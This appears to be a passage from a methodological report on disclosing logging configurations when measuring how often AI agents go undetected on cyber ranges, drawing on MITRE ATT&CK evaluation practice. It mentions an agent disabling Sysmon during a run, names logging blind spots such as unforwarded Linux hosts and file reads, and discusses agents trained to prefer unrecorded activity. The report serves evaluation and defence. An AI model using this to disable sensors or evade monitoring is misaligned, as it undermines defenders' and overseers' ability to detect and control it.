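Suppose an evaluator runs one agent 20 times on a range of 20 hosts in seven segments. In 9 of the runs, the SIEM raises no alert that matches the agent's actions, so the undetected share is 45% (95% confidence interval 23% to 68%). The evaluator publishes the following with the score.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Sysmon 15.15, downloaded edition, on 16 Windows hosts; Auditd on 4 Linux servers; one Zeek sensor |
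| Sensor configuration | sysmon-modular, balanced variant, plus two exclusions for the range's control software; file and SHA256 hash attached |
| Windows auditing | Microsoft's baseline, exported from all 16 hosts before and after each run; command lines on, script block logging off, no SACLs added |
| Host coverage | 16 of 20 hosts (80%); the Linux servers do not forward their records |
| EDR product | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint in detection-only mode, automatic response off; its alerts do not count towards the score |
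| Network sensor | Receives traffic between segments only; logged test files for all 21 pairs of segments and for none of the 7 transfers within a segment; worst loss 0.8% in 15 minutes |
| Forwarding | Wazuh 4.x; System, Security, Application and Sysmon channels; default exclusions kept; the buffer overflowed on one host in run 12 |
| Retention | All events that reached the SIEM, with arrival times; Auditd logs and packets from the software switches, saved but withheld from the detector |
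| Clocks | Largest error 0.4 seconds; an alert must come from the same host within 60 seconds |
| Changes | Defender updated itself between runs 8 and 9; in run 17, which went undetected, the agent stopped Sysmon on one host |

These entries help a reader interpret the 45%. The agent could search the Linux servers without leaving any host record in the SIEM. Reading files on the Windows hosts left no file access record either, because no SACL triggered one and the forwarder would have dropped it anyway. A company that monitors file access closely should therefore expect to catch this agent more often.

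The last entry lets the reader check whether the runs can be pooled. The agent went undetected in 4 of the 8 runs before the Defender update (50%) and in 5 of the 12 after it (42%). These shares show no sign of a shift, though with so few runs only a large one would be visible. Leaving out run 17, in which the agent interfered with a sensor, lowers the overall share of undetected runs from 45% to 42%.

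The evaluator also saved more data than the detector received, so it can replay the runs under other logging configurations. Suppose adding the Linux logs and internal packets lowers the number of undetected runs to 6, and keeping only Windows' default logs and the same Zeek sensor raises it to 14. The summary could then read, "undetected in 45% of runs under the stated configuration, and in 30% and 70% under two others".

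### How MITRE labels a changed configuration

Testers of security products faced this problem before testers of AI agents did. Since 2018, MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the catalogue of attack techniques, has re-enacted known groups' attacks step by step against commercial products. It publishes what each product detected, without scores or rankings. MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* says the published methodology gives context to results "where specific implementation details and timing matter".

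Vendors may change their product's configuration during the test, and MITRE labels any detection that depended on such a change. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reproduces the definitions from the first four rounds. In 2018, the evidence for such a detection had to include why the vendor made the change, how it did so and how a customer could request the same change. From the 2020 round on, MITRE distinguished three kinds of change, which roughly correspond to the factors of the detection formula.

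| MITRE's label | What the vendor changed | Factor affected |
|---|---|---|
| Data Sources | The sensor collects new information | r, the chance that a sensor records an action |
| Detection Logic | A new rule, or a different sensitivity | f, the chance that a rule fires on a record |
| UX (user experience) | The product displays data that it had already collected | d, if the detector is an analyst who could not see the data before |

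These labels would also suit tests of AI defenders, which can change their own telemetry. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, for instance, Opus 4.6 renewed an expired certificate and regained the use of Velociraptor. If a later detection had depended on Velociraptor, readers would have known from the label "Data Sources" that the range's original configuration could not have produced that detection.

MITRE also requires vendors to declare before the test which systems will have no sensor, and it marks attack steps on those systems as "Not Applicable" instead of "None". A stealth evaluation could make the same distinction between actions on hosts without a sensor and actions that an installed sensor missed.

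Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports that vendors in the 2024 round could change their configuration and repeat attack steps on an optional fourth day. The company, itself a participant, advises readers to treat detections from these repeats as information only, because real security teams cannot have the attacker try again. The detection phase also included 20 harmless activities, and an alert on any of them counted against the product. Without this check, a vendor could make its product more sensitive than any customer would tolerate.

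Advertising for the 2025 round shows why the label matters. Cynet claims 100% technique-level coverage in the initial run, with no configuration changes. Sophos claims 100% detection and discloses in a footnote that the figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. Trend Micro reports 100% analytic coverage among its "key outcomes after configuration change". A buyer who overlooked the footnote could think these results were equivalent. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out that detection after a change measures something different, which is whether a vendor that already knows the attack can make its product detect it.

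The labels do not show which policies a vendor changed, and they cannot prevent selective counting. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* reports that CrowdStrike advertised 100% coverage of 20 attack steps in the 2020 round. Those steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. The product raised an alarm for 64 of these (37%), recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, and missed 22.

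The future of the MITRE programme has become less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reports that Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* counts 11 participants that year, down from 19. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, admitted that his team does not always get the difficulty right and that its forum for consulting vendors had lapsed.

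MITRE lists transparency, consistency and rigour among its principles for 2026, and a May announcement by the vendor Field Effect indicates that the 2026 round is going ahead. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos and others have joined PIVOT, a programme run by the British company SE Labs. PIVOT will assess how much information a product gives defenders during and after an attack, and its first public results are due in early 2027.

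### Maps from sensors to techniques

Evaluators could also describe their logging in the terms of MITRE's catalogue, so that readers would not have to guess whether two products' "process events" are the same thing. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the part on company networks now contains 1,739 analytics, which describe how to detect a technique, and 106 data components, which are close to what we call event classes. An analytic can list the log sources it needs, each with a data component, the name of the log and a channel. MITRE's *Detection of Unauthorized Network Firewall Rule Modification* (2025), for example, refers to firewall logs that record when somebody changes or disables a rule. MITRE's *Process Creation* lists many possible sources for that one data component, including Linux's audit service.

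A related project links techniques to the event numbers of particular sensors. For running commands and scripts, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top 15 Techniques* lists Sysmon events 1, 7 and 30 and Windows events 4103, 4104, 4688 and 4696. Comparing this list with the filled-in example shows that the range recorded process launches (events 1 and 4688) but not the contents of PowerShell scripts (event 4104). The list should be used with some care, because event 30 is not among the 29 event types that Microsoft documents for Sysmon.

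Such mappings show which records could reveal a technique but do not require anyone to state which records a range kept. DeTT&CT, an open-source tool that began at the Dutch bank Rabobank, comes closer. Security teams use it to score each of their data sources from 0 to 5 on device coverage, field completeness, timeliness, consistency and retention. All but consistency correspond closely to the host coverage, audit detail, arrival times and retention in the disclosure list. The scores describe the quality of the records but not the settings that produced them. Two ranges could both score 3 for process records even if one lacks command lines on every host and the other lacks them on half.

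STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers chemical and biological tests of AI models. Those tests have no defender who reads logs, so a version for intrusion tests would need new items on telemetry.

### Blind spots and tiered access

Publishing the full logging configuration lets attackers see which activity leaves no record. This is a small concern if the range doesn't resemble any particular organisation, because the network is simulated and attackers can already study the public templates, Microsoft's defaults and Wazuh's manual.

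The concern is more serious when a range copies a real network. AISI's staging environment mirrored the defences of a production environment, so a complete account of the staging environment would largely describe the production one. A gap in a commercial EDR product may affect all of its customers, so an evaluator who finds one should tell the vendor before publishing it.

Most of the risk in publishing a logging configuration comes from details such as exclusion lists, which name the programs and folders that a sensor ignores. An intruder gains little from learning that the range recorded process launches on 80% of hosts. Evaluators can therefore publish event classes, coverage, loss, clock error and changes, and show the complete files only to reviewers who agree to keep them private. SE Labs plans something similar for PIVOT. Solicitors Journal's *Major cyber security vendors support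 new testing model* (2026) quotes SE Labs founder Simon Edwards as saying that the underlying evidence will be available to analysts at Gartner and Forrester, two research firms that advise buyers.

Under tiered access, most readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgement. Somebody also has to choose the reviewers, and a company that chooses its own may choose lenient ones.

Publishing a hash of the configuration file commits the evaluator to that file without revealing its contents. A reviewer who later receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. But if the file is an unmodified public template, anyone can identify it by hashing the public templates and comparing the results. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the file before hashing it, but two ranges with the same file would then publish different hashes, and readers could not use them to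 check whether the settings match.

Even plain hashes settle that question only when they match, which means the files are identical. When they differ, the sensor may still record the same events, because adding a single comment to the file changes its hash.

### Training against a published configuration

If developers know which records a benchmark collects, they could train an agent, on purpose or by accident, to prefer activity that the benchmark does not record. The agent's score would improve, but it would be no harder to notice elsewhere. Participants in MITRE's evaluations do adapt to a known test. MITRE names the attacker months in advance, and IT-Administrator quotes a marketer at the security company Exabeam who calls the resulting product settings "MITRE Mode" because no customer would run them in practice.

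Evaluators can protect a benchmark by publishing one configuration for development, scoring the agent under several others, and releasing those after the results. With replay, testing extra configurations takes little additional effort. MITRE has done something comparable with attacks. According to CyberScoop, it lets vendors adjust their products after the detection test and then runs a protection test with malicious activities they have not seen before. A large gap between an agent's scores on the published and withheld configurations would suggest that it had adapted to the published one, provided that comparable agents show no such gap.

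This protection lasts only until each configuration is released, and until then readers have to trust the evaluator's account of it. Many organisations also use the same few templates, so an agent that had learned to avoid detection under a popular one would be stealthier on their real networks. Keeping an evaluation's settings secret would not prevent this, because the templates are public.

### Licences and the cost of disclosure

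Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent, and a vendor may regard its detection logic as a trade secret. The disclosure list requires the settings that the evaluator chose, not the detection logic, which the evaluator usually cannot inspect. A report on a commercial product can still be detailed. Prinos and Brush published the identifiers of Microsoft's rules, the mode of each rule in each round and the number of events it produced.

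Other vendors may be less permissive. If a licence prevents an evaluator from naming the product, the report can still list the event classes that reached the defender and state whether the product blocked anything. Readers could then partly interpret the score, but they could not tell whether it applies to the product on their own network. If a licence forbids publishing the results, the evaluator can only negotiate with the vendor or choose another sensor.

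Much of the disclosure list is easy to produce. Exporting the audit policy from 20 hosts before and after each of 20 runs produces 800 small text files, which a script can collect unattended. The framework by Prinos and Brush already runs seven automated checks before every experiment, which can last up to four hours, so exporting the settings would add little work.

Other items take effort, because somebody has to test the network sensor between all pairs of segments, measure the clock errors and write the filters for replay. Even with full disclosure, a result may not be reproducible. Repeating the Horizon3.ai study exactly would require its commercial attack tool, an expensive Microsoft licence and a rented lab, and Microsoft's cloud service may have changed since.

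If journals or government institutes required all ten items at once, some evaluators might stop publishing stealth results. Vendors have already withdrawn from MITRE's evaluations, and Clancy accepted that participation takes a lot of staff time away from other projects. It seems better to require everyone to provide the exports that are easy to produce, and to require network tests and replay only for claims that depend on them, such as a ranking of agents.

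### One configuration among many

Real networks differ so much that a score from one may be a poor guide to the next, and published guidance does not remove these differences. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft advises customers to run each new Defender policy in audit mode for 30 days and add exclusions for their own business applications before letting it block. Two companies that follow this advice will end up with different exclusions. Prinos and Brush conclude that no single configuration is best for every organisation.

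This is a good argument against treating 45% as the agent's stealth, but it makes disclosure more useful. A security team that knows the settings behind a score can see where its own logging is richer or poorer than the range's, and so in which direction the score is likely to be wrong for its network.

Reporting a range over several configurations answers more of the objection. Three would be a reasonable minimum: the operating system's defaults, a published baseline, and the richest logging that a well-funded defender might use. If an agent goes undetected in 30% to 35% of runs under all three, its score probably depends little on the logging. If the range is 30% to 70%, readers need to find the configuration closest to their own before using any of the numbers.

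The reply is incomplete because a real network can easily fall outside the range, and because networks differ in more than their logging. Detection also depends on a company's ordinary traffic, its false alarms and the number of people who read its alerts, and replaying a cyber range's records under another Sysmon template changes none of these.
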